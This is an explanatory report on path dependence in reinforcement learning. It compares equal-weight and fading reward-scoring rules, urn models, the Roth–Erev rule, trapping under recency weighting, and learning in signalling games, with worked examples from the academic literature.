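# Path dependence in reinforcement learning: how early rewards and the weighting of past rewards shape what is learned

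## How a learner can weigh its past rewards

In reinforcement learning, a learner, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Nobody tells it which action was correct. It finds out about an action only by taking it, so its own choices determine what evidence it gets, and a little luck in the first few attempts can affect much of what follows. Learning is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order or accidents of early experience as well as on the rewards available. Probability theorists, economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all studied path dependence, mostly using different terms. Much of it depends on how the learner uses rewards it received long ago.

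The way a learner weighs past rewards is easiest to see in a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The learner repeatedly chooses between the same options, say A and B, and each gives a reward whose average the learner does not know. *Multi-arm Bandits*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, presents this as the simplest reinforcement learning problem. The reward arrives at once, so the learner never has to work out which of several earlier actions produced it. It still has to choose between exploiting the option that looks better and exploring the other in case that one is better.

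A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A bandit has only one situation, so with two options, A and B, the policy is just the probability of choosing A. Many learners compute that probability from a running score for each option, called its propensity. The simplest conversion makes the probabilities proportional to the scores, so if A has a score of 6 and B a score of 3, the learner picks A with probability 2/3. Another common conversion, softmax, makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

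### Four scoring rules

A learner can score an option by adding up its past rewards or averaging them, and it can count all past rewards equally or give older ones less weight. In the formulas below, $r$ is the reward the learner has just received from the option it chose, $S$ is the summed score, $Q$ is the averaged score, and $n$ is the number of times the learner has chosen that option, including this time.

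| | Sum of rewards | Average reward per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Past rewards count equally | $S \leftarrow S + r$ | $Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{1}{n}(r - Q)$ |
| Older rewards count for less | $S \leftarrow \varphi S + r$ | $Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$ |

"Cumulative weighting" means the equal-weight sum, in which the learner adds every reward to the total at full value and never discounts it. The fading sum multiplies the old total by a number $\varphi$ between 0 and 1 before adding the new reward. For both averages, the learner moves its current estimate part of the way towards the new reward. If that part is $1/n$ on the $n$th reward, the result is the ordinary average. If it is a fixed fraction $\alpha$, called the step size, a reward from $k$ choices of that option ago has the weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest reward has a weight of one half, the one before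 it a quarter, and so on.

Psychologists call the fading average the delta rule and the fading sum the decay rule. Worthy, Otto and colleagues (2018) compare the two as models of human choice in *A Case of Divergent Predictions Made by Delta and Decay Rule*. The rules also differ in which scores they change: the delta rule updates only the score of the option just chosen, while the decay rule shrinks every score on every trial, including those of options the learner did not choose. Worthy and colleagues note that the decay rule therefore predicts more repetition of earlier choices, as long as the rewards are gains rather than losses. Setting $\varphi = 1$ in the decay rule removes the fading and gives the equal-weight sum.

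### The same history under each rule

Suppose a learner makes eight choices in the order A, A, A, B, A, A, A, B. Option A pays 4 on the first try, then 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Option B pays 3 both times. The learner has chosen A three times as often as B, but A has paid an average of 2 per choice and B has paid 3. All scores start at zero, the fading sum uses $\varphi = 0.9$, and the fading average uses $\alpha = 0.5$.

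| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of A next, if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| Fading sum | 7.33 | 4.97 | 60% |
| Equal-weight average | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Fading average | 1.25 | 2.25 | 36% |

Both sums put A ahead, and both averages put B ahead. A sum depends on how much reward an option gives per try and how often the learner has tried it, and in this history the number of tries outweighs the reward per try. A high total also makes the learner choose A more often, and each of those choices adds to A's total. An average avoids this feedback loop because choosing A again raises its average only if the new reward is above that average.

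A's lucky opening reward of 4 still makes up a third of its equal-weight total, but it counts for only 1/64 of its value in the fading average. The fading average gives A a score of 1.25, which is close to its recent rewards.

The split between sums and averages depends on the settings. With $\varphi = 0.5$, the fading sum puts B ahead, by 3.19 to 1.13, because a total that loses half its value at every step reflects little more than the latest reward, and B came last. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the fading average wrongly puts A ahead, by 0.87 to 0.57, because both scores are still climbing from zero and A has had six steps to climb while B has had only two. A's lead disappears with more choices of B.

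Averaging past rewards removes the advantage an option gets from having been chosen often, but it does not by itself protect a learner from early bad luck. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes a gambler who always plays the arm with the higher average so far. If the better arm starts with a run of bad luck, the gambler may never return to it, so its average stays misleadingly low. Pemantle cites a remedy in which the gambler keeps exploring, playing the apparently worse arm with a small probability that shrinks over time.

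### Why equal weighting slows learning down

Take the learner with the equal-weight sums of 12 and 6, and let B pay another 3. A's share of the total drops from 66.7% to 57.1%. Now suppose that the learner had lived through the same history ten times over, so that the sums stand at 120 and 60. The same reward moves A's share only to 65.6%. After a hundred repetitions it moves the share to 66.6%, which is hardly at all. In general, if the total is $T$ and A's share is $p$, a reward $r$ for B lowers A's share by

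$$\frac{r\,p}{T + r},$$

and $T$ grows for as long as the learner keeps collecting rewards. Early rewards arrive while the total is small and move the policy a great deal. Later ones arrive when it is large, although every reward enters the sum at the same weight.

Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*, describe this as a general difference between two classes of model. When all past steps count equally, the $n$th step makes up only about $1/n$ of the learning so far. When the past fades by a fraction $x$ per step ($x$ is $1 - \varphi$ in the notation above), the newest step's share falls in the same way at first but then levels off at roughly $x$. For example, if $\varphi = 0.9$ and each choice brings in about 2.25, the average in the example, the total levels off near 22.5, where the tenth lost at each step equals the reward added. A reward of 3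 then makes up about an eighth of the total, whether it comes at the hundredth choice or the millionth.

The equal-weight average slows down too, since its step is $1/n$. Its slowing does little harm when the payoffs stay the same, because the estimate is approaching the option's true average payoff. But if the payoffs change, an average over a thousand old rewards needs very many new ones to catch up.

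### Two meanings of "discounting"

The literature uses the word "discount" for two unrelated things. In most work on reinforcement learning the discount factor, written $\gamma$ (gamma), applies to the future. A learner whose actions have delayed consequences tries to maximise

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards worth less than near ones. It sets how far-sighted the goal is.

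Models of learning in economics and psychology often apply the word "discount" to past rewards. Camerer and Ho (1999) built a family of learning rules for games in which each strategy has an "attraction", a score much like a propensity, and two discount rates control how much earlier learning carries over. One setting of the parameters gives cumulative reinforcement. Pemantle and Skyrms also use "discounted" to describe models that discount the past.

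$\varphi$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated, even when they have the same value. With $\varphi = 0.9$, a reward from ten choices ago counts for about 35% of its original value in today's score. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% as much in today's goal. A learner can discount distant future rewards heavily and still give its oldest experience full weight, or the reverse. In a bandit, each choice affects only the reward that immediately follows it, so $\gamma$ has no effect, but $\varphi$ can determine which option the learner ends up with. This report uses "recency weighting" for the fading of old rewards and "discount factor" only for $\gamma$.

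### Policies without a table of scores

Larger systems rarely keep a separate score for each action. A neural-network policy is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each action. A training run is the process of learning from the initial weights to the final ones, through many rounds of acting, receiving reward and adjusting the weights. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, with new data or a new reward.

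A neural network doesn't keep a running total of the reward from each action. An old reward affects later behavior only through the changes it made to the weights, unless the engineers also store the experience and train on it again. How much the past counts therefore depends on the training procedure, and one has to work it out from the size of the updates and the data used to compute them. This matters in practice for fine-tuning, where the early history is an entire earlier training run.

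### Three grades of path dependence

Chance events early in training can affect what is learned to different degrees. In the mildest case, slow fading, the learner eventually favors the best option, but an early lead for another option delays this, sometimes beyond any practical length of training. With lasting influence, early chance events change the long-run outcome, although the learner still chooses every option now and then. With trapping, the learner chooses only one option after some point.

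The equal-weight sum with proportional choice can produce either of the milder grades, depending on the payoffs. If A and B gave equal rewards from now on, the learner with totals of 12 for A and 6 for B would make two-thirds of its choices from A and so, on average, get two-thirds of its new reward there. A's share of the total would have no tendency to rise or fall, so any early imbalance due to chance would tend to persist. The standard model of this is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. After every draw, the ball goes back together with another of the same colour. Pemantle explains that the proportion of red always settles down, but to a random value, and with this start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Economists call this "lock-in", but it is lasting influence rather than trapping, because both colours keep turning up.

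Suppose B keeps giving a reward of 3 and A keeps giving a reward of 2. B gets only a third of the choices but brings in about 43% of the new reward, so its share slowly rises and B eventually wins, though this can take a very long time. Pemantle gives the rate for two medical treatments that succeed with probabilities $p$ and $q$, where $p$ is larger and only a success adds to the score of the treatment used. The chance of assigning the worse treatment at step $n$ shrinks like $n^{-(p-q)/p}$. With success rates of 60% and 40%, halving that chance takes eight times as many patients. With 50% and 45%, it takes about a thousand times as many.

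Recency weighting keeps the learner responsive, but under proportional choice it can make path dependence worse. Suppose the learner picks A many times in a row. With equal-weight sums, B's score stays the same while A's total grows steadily, so after $k$ such choices the chance of choosing B next is of the order of $1/k$. The series $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, which is enough to make it certain that the learner will choose B again. With a fading sum, B's score shrinks to $\varphi^k$ times its old value. The chances of choosing B then add up to a finite number, so the learner may never choose B again, even if B is the better option. Pemantle reports a related result for a scheme that divides money between two investments. When the steps shrink more slowly than $1/n$, the learner may choose the better investment only finitely often.

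Whether the starting point has a lasting effect depends on whether a neglected option can recover. Pemantle also describes an older psychological model in which a person repeatedly guesses whether a lamp will flash. Each outcome moves the probability of guessing "yes" a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1 or 0. A wrong guess raises the probability of the opposite guess, so the person never stops making either guess. In the long run, the probability keeps fluctuating in a stable pattern instead of settling on a random limit. The starting point therefore has no lasting effect, even though this model also has a constant step.

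One can tell the grades apart by running many copies of a learner that differ only by chance and comparing them after, for example, a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand choices. Under lasting influence, the copies settle on different shares of choices for each option, and the spread between them stays about the same as the runs get longer. Under slow fading, the copies gradually move towards the same best option. Under trapping, each copy eventually stops choosing every option but one for good. A share close to zero doesn't establish trapping, because an option's share can also get that low under slow fading. One also has to check how quickly the remaining chance of choosing that option is falling.

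A simulation can also miss a trap by stopping too early. Pemantle and Skyrms studied a model in which every member of a small group repeatedly invites two others to interact. Past meetings make future ones more likely, but their influence fades. They cite a proof that the group must eventually break up into cliques of three to five that meet only among themselves. In simulations with six members and a steep fading rate of 0.4 per round, the group always split into two groups of three. At a rate of 0.2, all six members stayed well connected through runs of several thousand rounds. The theorem applies at both rates, but the time before a split grows exponentially in $1/x$, where $x$ is the fading rate, and the simulations at 0.2 ended long before a split could be expected.

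## The Roth–Erev rule and the urn model

Economists call the equal-weight sum with proportional choice the Roth–Erev rule. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used it to model how people change their behaviour as they play a game again and again. Every option $i$ starts with some positive propensity $S_i$. In each round the learner picks an option with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{S_i}{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_K},$$

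where $K$ is the number of options, and then adds the reward to the propensity of the option it picked. The other propensities stay as they were. The rule needs positive rewards, because a large enough loss would push a propensity below zero and the formula would no longer give a probability. The starting propensities stand for whatever inclinations the learner brings to the task.

Roth and Erev wanted a rule that fits two old findings about learning in people and animals. The law of effect, which goes back to Edward Thorndike in 1898, is that choices that led to good outcomes are more likely to recur. The power law of practice is that learning curves start steep and then flatten. The rule produces both effects because a reward raises the score of the chosen option, and the growing total makes each further reward matter less. Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*,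 trace the proportional form to Richard Herrnstein, who in 1970 formulated the law of effect as the matching law, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to the rewards accumulated from it. Herrnstein reported supporting laboratory data from both humans and animals.

How much the starting propensities matter depends on the task. Roth and Erev looked at experiments from the United States, Japan, Israel and Slovenia in which people played ten rounds against changing opponents. In a market game, nine buyers bid for one object, and in all four countries the bids climbed quickly towards the highest possible price. In an ultimatum game, one player proposed how to split 1,000 tokens and the other could accept or leave both with nothing. The most common opening demand was 500 in every country. By the tenth round it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it was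 600 in Israel, and demands in Japan peaked at both 550 and 600. Simulated learners also reached the same outcome in the market game from a wide range of starting points. In the ultimatum game, when Roth and Erev started them from each country's early behaviour, their paths diverged much as the people's had.

Ten rounds reveal little about the long run, and Roth and Erev found that models with different long-run predictions fit the data about equally well. They argued that the intermediate term deserves more attention than the limit. Under this rule, behavior in the intermediate term can differ greatly from behavior in the limit, and the mathematics of urns shows by how much.

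### Choosing as drawing from an urn

Suppose each option has its own colour, and an urn contains balls of each colour in numbers equal to the options' propensities. Choosing in proportion to propensities is then the same as drawing a ball at random. The learner puts the ball back and adds new balls of the same colour, equal in number to the reward. The model also works with fractional numbers of balls.

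Statisticians developed the same scheme for clinical trials. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, study it as a way to assign patients to treatments. The colour of the ball drawn decides which treatment the next patient gets, and a better response adds more balls of that colour. This serves an ethical aim as well as a scientific one, because fewer patients receive the inferior treatment as evidence builds up. An earlier version by Durham and colleagues (1998) adds one ball after a success and none after a failure. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is exactly the Roth–Erev rule, so theorems proved for trial designs also apply to learners who follow that rule.

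### When the options pay the same

If every choice brings a reward of 1 and the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the scheme is Pólya's urn. Its random limit follows from a short calculation. The probability of drawing red, red, black is $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14 = \frac1{12}$. The probability of red, black, red is $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24$, which is also $\frac1{12}$. The order of the colours never matters. Any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has probability

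$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences. Multiplying the two gives $1/(n+1)$, whatever $k$ is. After 100 draws, then, 0 reds, 50 reds and 100 reds are all equally likely, and as the draws continue the final share of red is uniform between 0 and 1.

The first draw affects the likely outcome. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the final share $x$ of red has density $2x$ instead of a uniform density. The chance that red ends in the majority is then $1 - (\frac12)^2 = \frac34$. After two reds in a row, the density is $3x^2$ and the chance is $\frac78$.

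Nothing in the urn favours the leader, however. If red's share is $p$ and the urn holds $T$ balls, red gains a ball with probability $p$, so its expected share after the next draw is

$$\frac{pT + p}{T+1} = p.$$

The leading color gets more new balls, but only in proportion to its existing lead, and each later draw changes the shares less. The first $n$ draws account for a fraction $n/(n+2)$ of the variance in red's final share. The first draw accounts for a third, the first two for half, and the first eighteen for nine-tenths.

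One learner's history, however long, can't show whether its preference grew out of early luck or was there from the start. Pemantle explains that the probability of a sequence of draws doesn't depend on their order, so by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the draws have the same statistics as tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random before the first toss. Repeated runs from the same start can distinguish the two cases, and so can an intervention. Forcing the first draw to be red instead of black raises red's expected final share by 1/3, while forcing the hundredth raises it by only 1/102.

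The size of the rewards relative to the starting propensities controls how far apart the runs end up. May and Flournoy state that if an urn starts with $b$ black and $w$ white balls and gains $m$ balls per draw, the final share of black follows a beta distribution with parameters $b/m$ and $w/m$. If both propensities start at 10 and each reward is 1, the chance is about 93% that the final share lies between 30% and 70%. If the propensities start at 1 and each reward is 10, the chance is about 81% that one of the two identical options ends up with more than 90% of the choices. The same formula holds when the reward is $m$ after a success and nothing after a failure, as long as both options succeed equally often. Nobody has an explicit formula for most other kinds of random reward, but May and Flournoy prove that neither option's share goes to zero when the average rewards are equal.

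### When one option pays more

Let the better option pay $u_1$ on average and the worse one $u_2$. To see where the learner is heading, one can replace each random step by its average. The probability $p$ of choosing the worse option then changes per round by about

$$\frac{p\,(u_2 - \bar u)}{T},$$

where $\bar u$ is the average reward under the current probabilities and $T$ is the total of the scores. Since $u_2$ is below $\bar u$, $p$ falls. Biologists use the same equation, the replicator dynamics, for competing types in a population, where a type spreads if it does better than the population's average.

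Rustichini (1999), in *Optimal properties of stimulus response learning models*, claimed that a single decision maker ends up choosing the better option, but Hopkins and Posch report that the proof was incomplete. The standard theorem requires the good outcome to attract every starting point, and this condition fails because a learner whose probability of choosing the better option is exactly zero stays at zero. A learner with positive propensities never has a probability of exactly zero, but the probability could, in principle, drift towards zero fast enough never to recover.

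In a variant of the rule by the economist Brian Arthur, the learner rescales all its propensities after every round $n$ so that they add up to $Cn$, for some fixed number $C$. The average movement has the same direction as under the original rule, but the learner can settle on the worse option. Hopkins and Posch cite a proof by Posch that this happens with positive probability when the options pay 2 and 1 and $C$ is below 1. It cannot happen if $C$ is larger than every payoff.

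The difference comes from how fast a neglected option loses its share. Suppose Arthur's learner keeps picking the option that pays 1. Each reward makes up about $1/(Cn)$ of the total, so the other option's share falls like $n^{-1/C}$. With $C = \frac12$ the share falls like $1/n^2$, and the chances of choosing that option add up to a finite number, so the learner may never return to it. With $C = 3$ the share falls like $n^{-1/3}$, the sum is infinite, and the learner is bound to return. Under the Roth–Erev rule the neglected share falls like $1/n$, as in the previous section. That sum is also infinite, so the rule avoids trapping, but only narrowly, because the sum grows only logarithmically.

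Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a single decision maker cannot converge to an inferior action. Hopkins and Posch, who knew the work as a preprint, credit Beggs with this result and extended the argument to games. Durham and colleagues had meanwhile proved it for the success-or-failure urn by a different method. Hopkins and Posch stress that the earlier claims were essentially right and only the methods of proof were wrong.

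#### How long the better option takes

The speed also follows from the averaged motion. Each score grows at its option's average reward times the chance of choosing it:

$$\frac{dS_1}{dt} = u_1\frac{S_1}{S_1+S_2}, \qquad \frac{dS_2}{dt} = u_2\frac{S_2}{S_1+S_2}.$$

In percentage terms, $S_2$ always grows $u_2/u_1$ times as fast as $S_1$. This means that

$$S_2 = c\,S_1^{\,u_2/u_1},$$

where the starting scores determine the constant $c$. Once the better option dominates, $S_1$ is close to $u_1 t$, and the probability of choosing the worse option is roughly

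$$c\,(u_1 t)^{-(1 - u_2/u_1)}.$$

The exponent matches the rate for two medical treatments in the previous section. The derivation also shows that the early history enters through the constant $c$, which multiplies the worse option's share at every later time.

With average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the exponent is $-\frac16$, so halving the worse option's share takes $2^6 = 64$ times as many rounds. A learner that starts with twice the score for the worse option has twice the $c$, so it needs 64 times as many rounds to reach the same share. The table shows what the averaged equations give from three starting points, ignoring any randomness after the start.

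| Starting scores (better, worse) | Rounds until the worse option's chance is 25% | Rounds until it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 48 | 31,000 |
| 1, 1 | 1,700 | 1,000,000 |
| 1, 2 | 109,000 | 64,000,000 |

When two learners' starting scores differ by one point for each of the two options, worth about two average rewards, one learner mostly chooses well after fifty rounds while the other needs a hundred thousand. In an actual run, the rewards of the first few rounds produce differences of this size by chance. The learner does come to favor the better option eventually, so the early influence fades, but so slowly that an observer who stopped after ten thousand rounds could easily think it was permanent.

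May and Flournoy prove that the random process follows the same law as the averaged one. If $N(n)$ is the number of times the learner has chosen the worse option in $n$ rounds, then $N(n)/n^{u_2/u_1}$ converges to a positive, finite random number. The exponent is the same in every run, but the limit varies by chance from run to run. The result holds for any bounded, non-negative rewards. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) extends the analysis to more than two treatments, where the suitably scaled counts also converge to positive, finite limits.

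The exponent depends on the ratio of the average rewards, not their difference. If an experimenter adds 1 to every reward, so that the averages become 1.6 and 1.5, the difference stays the same, but the number of rounds must now grow by a factor of 65,536 to halve the worse option's share. The constant bonus adds to the score of whichever option the learner chooses, so it mostly rewards repetition.

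### Fading scores and traps

Letting old rewards fade looks like the natural cure. In fact Roth and Erev suggested it themselves, among other changes that improved the fit to their data. In the averaged equations it works very well. If every score loses a fraction $x$ per round, the total levels off at about $u_1/x$, and the ratio of the worse score to the better one shrinks like

$$e^{-x(1-u_2/u_1)\,t}$$

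instead of like a power of $t$. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and $x = 0.01$, the ratio halves about every 420 rounds, however late in the run. An equal-weight learner would need 64 times the whole history so far.

The averaged equations leave out the danger, which comes from runs of luck. Take $x = 0.1$ and suppose that option A pays 1 every time. The total then holds steady at 10. Let B's score be 1, so that the learner picks B next with a chance of 10%. If it picks A instead, B's chance drops to 9%, then to 8.1%, and so on. The probability that it never picks B again is

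$$(1 - 0.1)(1 - 0.09)(1 - 0.081)\cdots \approx 0.36.$$

This product doesn't depend on B's payoff, so the learner is as likely to stop choosing an excellent option for good as a poor one. An equal-weight learner with the same scores, 9 and 1, avoids B for the next thousand rounds with probability $9/1009$, or less than 1%, and this probability goes to zero as the rounds continue. Slower fading also makes the learner much less likely to abandon B permanently. At $x = 0.01$, with B's score again a tenth of the total, the chance of never returning to B is about one in 29,000.

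Oyarzun and Ruf (2018), in *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates*, study a learner that behaves much like one using a fading sum whose total has levelled off. It chooses between two arms, each of which either succeeds or fails. A success moves the chosen arm's probability a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and a failure changes nothing. The better arm's probability rises on average in every round, but with positive probability the learner chooses the worse arm for ever.

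How often this happens depends on the size of the step. If the arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and the learner starts out equally likely to choose either, treating the choice probability as a random walk with drift suggests that roughly one run in seven ends on the worse arm with a step of 0.1. With a step of 0.02, it is about one in 10,000. Oyarzun and Ruf prove more generally that a small enough step brings the chance of ending on the best action as close to 1 as one likes. But how small the step must be depends on the payoffs, which the learner doesn't know. This problem goes away if the step shrinks over time as it does in the Roth–Erev rule.

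Pemantle and Skyrms cite a theorem of Herman Rubin that if the past fades in Pólya's urn, the process is certain to reach a point after which only one colour is ever drawn. They write that Roth–Erev models with fading also get trapped in this way, while the version without fading does not.

#### How long a trap takes to close

The waiting time depends on whether anything slows the learner's move towards a single option. In a fading Pólya urn, nothing does. Red's share moves like a random walk with steps of about $x$, so one colour takes over after on the order of $1/x^2$ rounds. With equal starting shares, the random-walk approximation gives about 140 rounds for $x = 0.1$ and 14,000 for $x = 0.01$.

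Pemantle and Skyrms analyse the opposite case, in which the learner without fading would settle on a stable mixture. In one of their examples, one draws two balls from an urn, adds another of the same colour if they match, and adds one of each colour if they differ. The rarer colour's share rises on average, so the shares tend back to one-half. The version with fading reaches a trap only after a long, nearly unbroken run of chance draws against this tendency. The length of the run required grows in proportion to $1/x$, so its probability shrinks exponentially and the waiting time grows like $e^{c/x}$ for some constant $c$. Until then, the learner behaves almost exactly as if nothing faded.

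That is why the group of six in the previous section, whose members repeatedly choose two others to meet, took so long to split at low fading rates. Pemantle and Skyrms counted outcomes over 1,000 runs at each rate and found that they change abruptly as the rate varies. They also simulated a hunting game with six stag hunters and six hare hunters. Hare hunters earn 3 whoever their partners are. Stag hunters earn 4 if both partners are also stag hunters, and nothing otherwise. A hare hunter can get into the habit of visiting stag hunters, who earn nothing from these meetings and never choose the hare hunter in return.

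| Fading rate $x$ | Runs in which the group of six split into two cliques (of 1,000) | Runs in which a hare hunter still met a stag hunter after 10,000 rounds (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 384 |
| 0.4 | 994 | 217 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 74 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | – | 0 |

The runs behind the middle column lasted up to a million rounds. In the hunting game, slow fading helps for a different reason. When two hare hunters meet, both become more likely to invite the other, so those ties grow faster on average than ties to stag hunters. Slower fading gives this advantage more time to take effect before a chance run of similar choices locks a hunter in. A hare hunter who does get locked in loses nothing, since a hare is worth 3 whoever the hunter meets. Pemantle and Skyrms say the loss falls on the other hare hunters, who miss out on meetings with that hunter.

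### Spillovers, floors and random forgetting

A learner can become trapped only if an option's chance of selection falls fast enough. One way to prevent this is to credit part of each reward to the options the learner did not choose. Friedman's urn does this with two colours by adding $\alpha$ balls of the drawn colour and $\beta$ of the other after each draw. Pemantle reports that for any positive $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$, each colour's share converges to one-half rather than to a random limit, even when $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 1$.

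The size of the spillover still matters a lot in practice. When $\alpha$ is more than three times $\beta$, the imbalance between the colours shrinks like $n^{-2\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $n$ is the number of draws. With $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 1$, halving the imbalance takes 32 times as many draws. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 1$, it takes about $10^{150}$ times as many, so the early lead lasts through any feasible run.

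Spillover also has a drawback when one option is better. Suppose two options pay 3 and 2, and a tenth of every reward is added to the other option's score. The shares again converge to fixed values that do not depend on the early history, but the worse option's share converges to about 24%, whereas without spillover it would go to zero.

A floor under the scores works more directly. In *Reinforcement with Fading Memories*, Xu and Yun (2019) combine such a floor with random forgetting. Their learner stays with an action for a while and collects unit rewards at that action's rate, $\lambda_k$ for action $k$. It forgets each reward at a random moment, at rate $\mu$, so a memory lasts $1/\mu$ on average. It reconsiders its action at random moments, at rate $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of Friedman's urn), and picks each action with probability proportional to the number of rewards remembered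 for that action or to a floor $\alpha$, whichever is larger. Xu and Yun study the long-run behaviour when memories last long, with a floor proportional to the average memory span, $\alpha = \alpha_0/\mu$.

The outcome depends on whether reconsidering or forgetting is faster. Their example has four actions with reward rates of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$.

| Action's reward rate | Share of time if the learner reconsiders much faster than it forgets | Share of time if it forgets much faster than it reconsiders |
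|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81% | 37% |
| 6 | 6% | 29% |
| 4 | 6% | 21% |
| 2 | 6% | 13% |

When the learner reconsiders often, new rewards for an action must balance the ones it forgets. For an action above the floor, this happens only if the total of all the scores, counting the floor where it applies, equals $\lambda_k/\mu$. Two actions with different reward rates can't both meet this condition, so only one stays above the floor, and Xu and Yun show that it is the best one. The others each get the floor's share, however close they are to the best, so raising the second action's rate from 6 to 7.9 would not change the long-run shares.

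A learner that rarely reconsiders has forgotten almost everything except its current action by the time it next has a choice. It then has many memories of that action and only the floor for the others. A more rewarding action leaves more memories and is more likely to be chosen again, but its advantage is only roughly proportional to its reward rate.

A high floor can undo the benefit of frequent reconsidering. In the example, if $\alpha_0$ exceeds 2 (the best rate divided by the number of actions), the fast-updating learner chooses all four actions equally often, because it switches too quickly for any action to collect enough remembered rewards to rise above the floor. The slow-updating learner still mildly prefers the best action, spending about 30% of its time on it when $\alpha_0 = 3$.

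In both regimes the long-run distribution is unique, so the learner's initial memories have no lasting effect. Xu and Yun contrast their random forgetting, which can erase all memories of an action, with smooth forgetting, in which every old reward keeps some small weight forever. Without the floor, random forgetting would trap the learner as soon as an action's last remembered reward vanished, because the probability of that action would be exactly zero and the learner could never choose it again. Smooth forgetting brings the probability close to zero and may or may not produce a trap in a given stretch of time.

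## Learners in games: signalling and poker

A single learner who follows the Roth–Erev rule eventually comes to favour the better of two options, however slowly. The proof assumes that each option's average reward stays the same. This does not hold in a game, because a player's reward from an action depends on what the other players do, and they are learning too. A chance event early in one player's learning changes the rewards available to another player, whose adaptation can make the effect permanent.

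### Two learners who need a common code

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which two players have to invent a language. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends one of several terms to a receiver. The receiver sees only the term and picks an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players get a reward if the receiver picks it. No term means anything at the start. With three states and three terms, six codes give each state its own term, and all six work perfectly.

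*The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) simulates this game with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls labelled with terms, and the receiver has one urn for each term, holding balls labelled with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each label. In each play, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state, and the receiver draws one from the urn for the term the sender drew. If the play succeeds, each player adds another ball with the drawn label to the urn they used. This is the Roth–Erev rule, applied separately to each state and each term.

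With more than two states, the players can settle into what game theorists call a partial pooling equilibrium, in which some states share a term. Suppose the sender uses term 1 in both state 1 and state 2, and picks between terms 2 and 3 at random in state 3. The receiver answers term 1 with act 1 or act 2, equally often, and answers terms 2 and 3 with act 3. The players then always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in states 1 and 2. If the states are equally likely, the average payoff is

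$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1\right) = \tfrac23.$$

The players could reach a perfect code, with a payoff of 1, by using one of state 3's two terms for state 2 instead. But neither player benefits from changing alone. If the sender switches to a perfect code, with term 1 for state 1, term 2 for state 2 and term 3 for state 3, the receiver still answers term 2 with act 3. State 2 now always ends in failure, and the payoff drops to $\frac13(\frac12 + 0 + 1) = \frac12$. If instead the receiver starts answering term 2 with act 2, the players fail whenever the sender uses term 2 in state 3, and the payoff again drops to $\frac12$. Each player's habits are a best response to the other's, so the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

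Occasional experiments don't necessarily lead the players to learn the new meaning. After $n$ plays without a success for that meaning, the chance that the sender tries term 2 in state 2 is of the order of $1/n$, and so is the chance that the receiver answers term 2 with act 2. Each player keeps experimenting for ever, as a single learner would under this rule, but a reward requires both experiments in the same play. The chance of that is of the order of $1/n^2$, which has a finite sum over all plays. The players may therefore never again succeed with the new meaning, which is a case of lasting influence rather than trapping.

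Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that this happens under the equal-weight rule, for any number of equally likely states. If a pattern sorts all the states and terms into groups, and each group has either one state and at least one term or one term and at least one state, the players settle on that pattern with positive probability. The example above meets this condition because one group has states 1 and 2 and term 1, and the other has state 3 and terms 2 and 3. With only two states and two terms, a shared term would leave the other term with no state to stand for, so only the perfect codes meet the condition. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Argiento and colleagues that two learners in this two-state game always reach a perfect code.

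The number of groups also determines the payoff. The probabilities of the receiver's answers to a term add up to 1, so the states that share a term together contribute as much success as a single state with its own term. A pattern with $g$ groups and $N$ states therefore succeeds in a fraction $g/N$ of plays.

### How often the players fail

Barrett and Zollman ran each version of the game 1,000 times, for a million plays per run, and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80%.

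| States and terms | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

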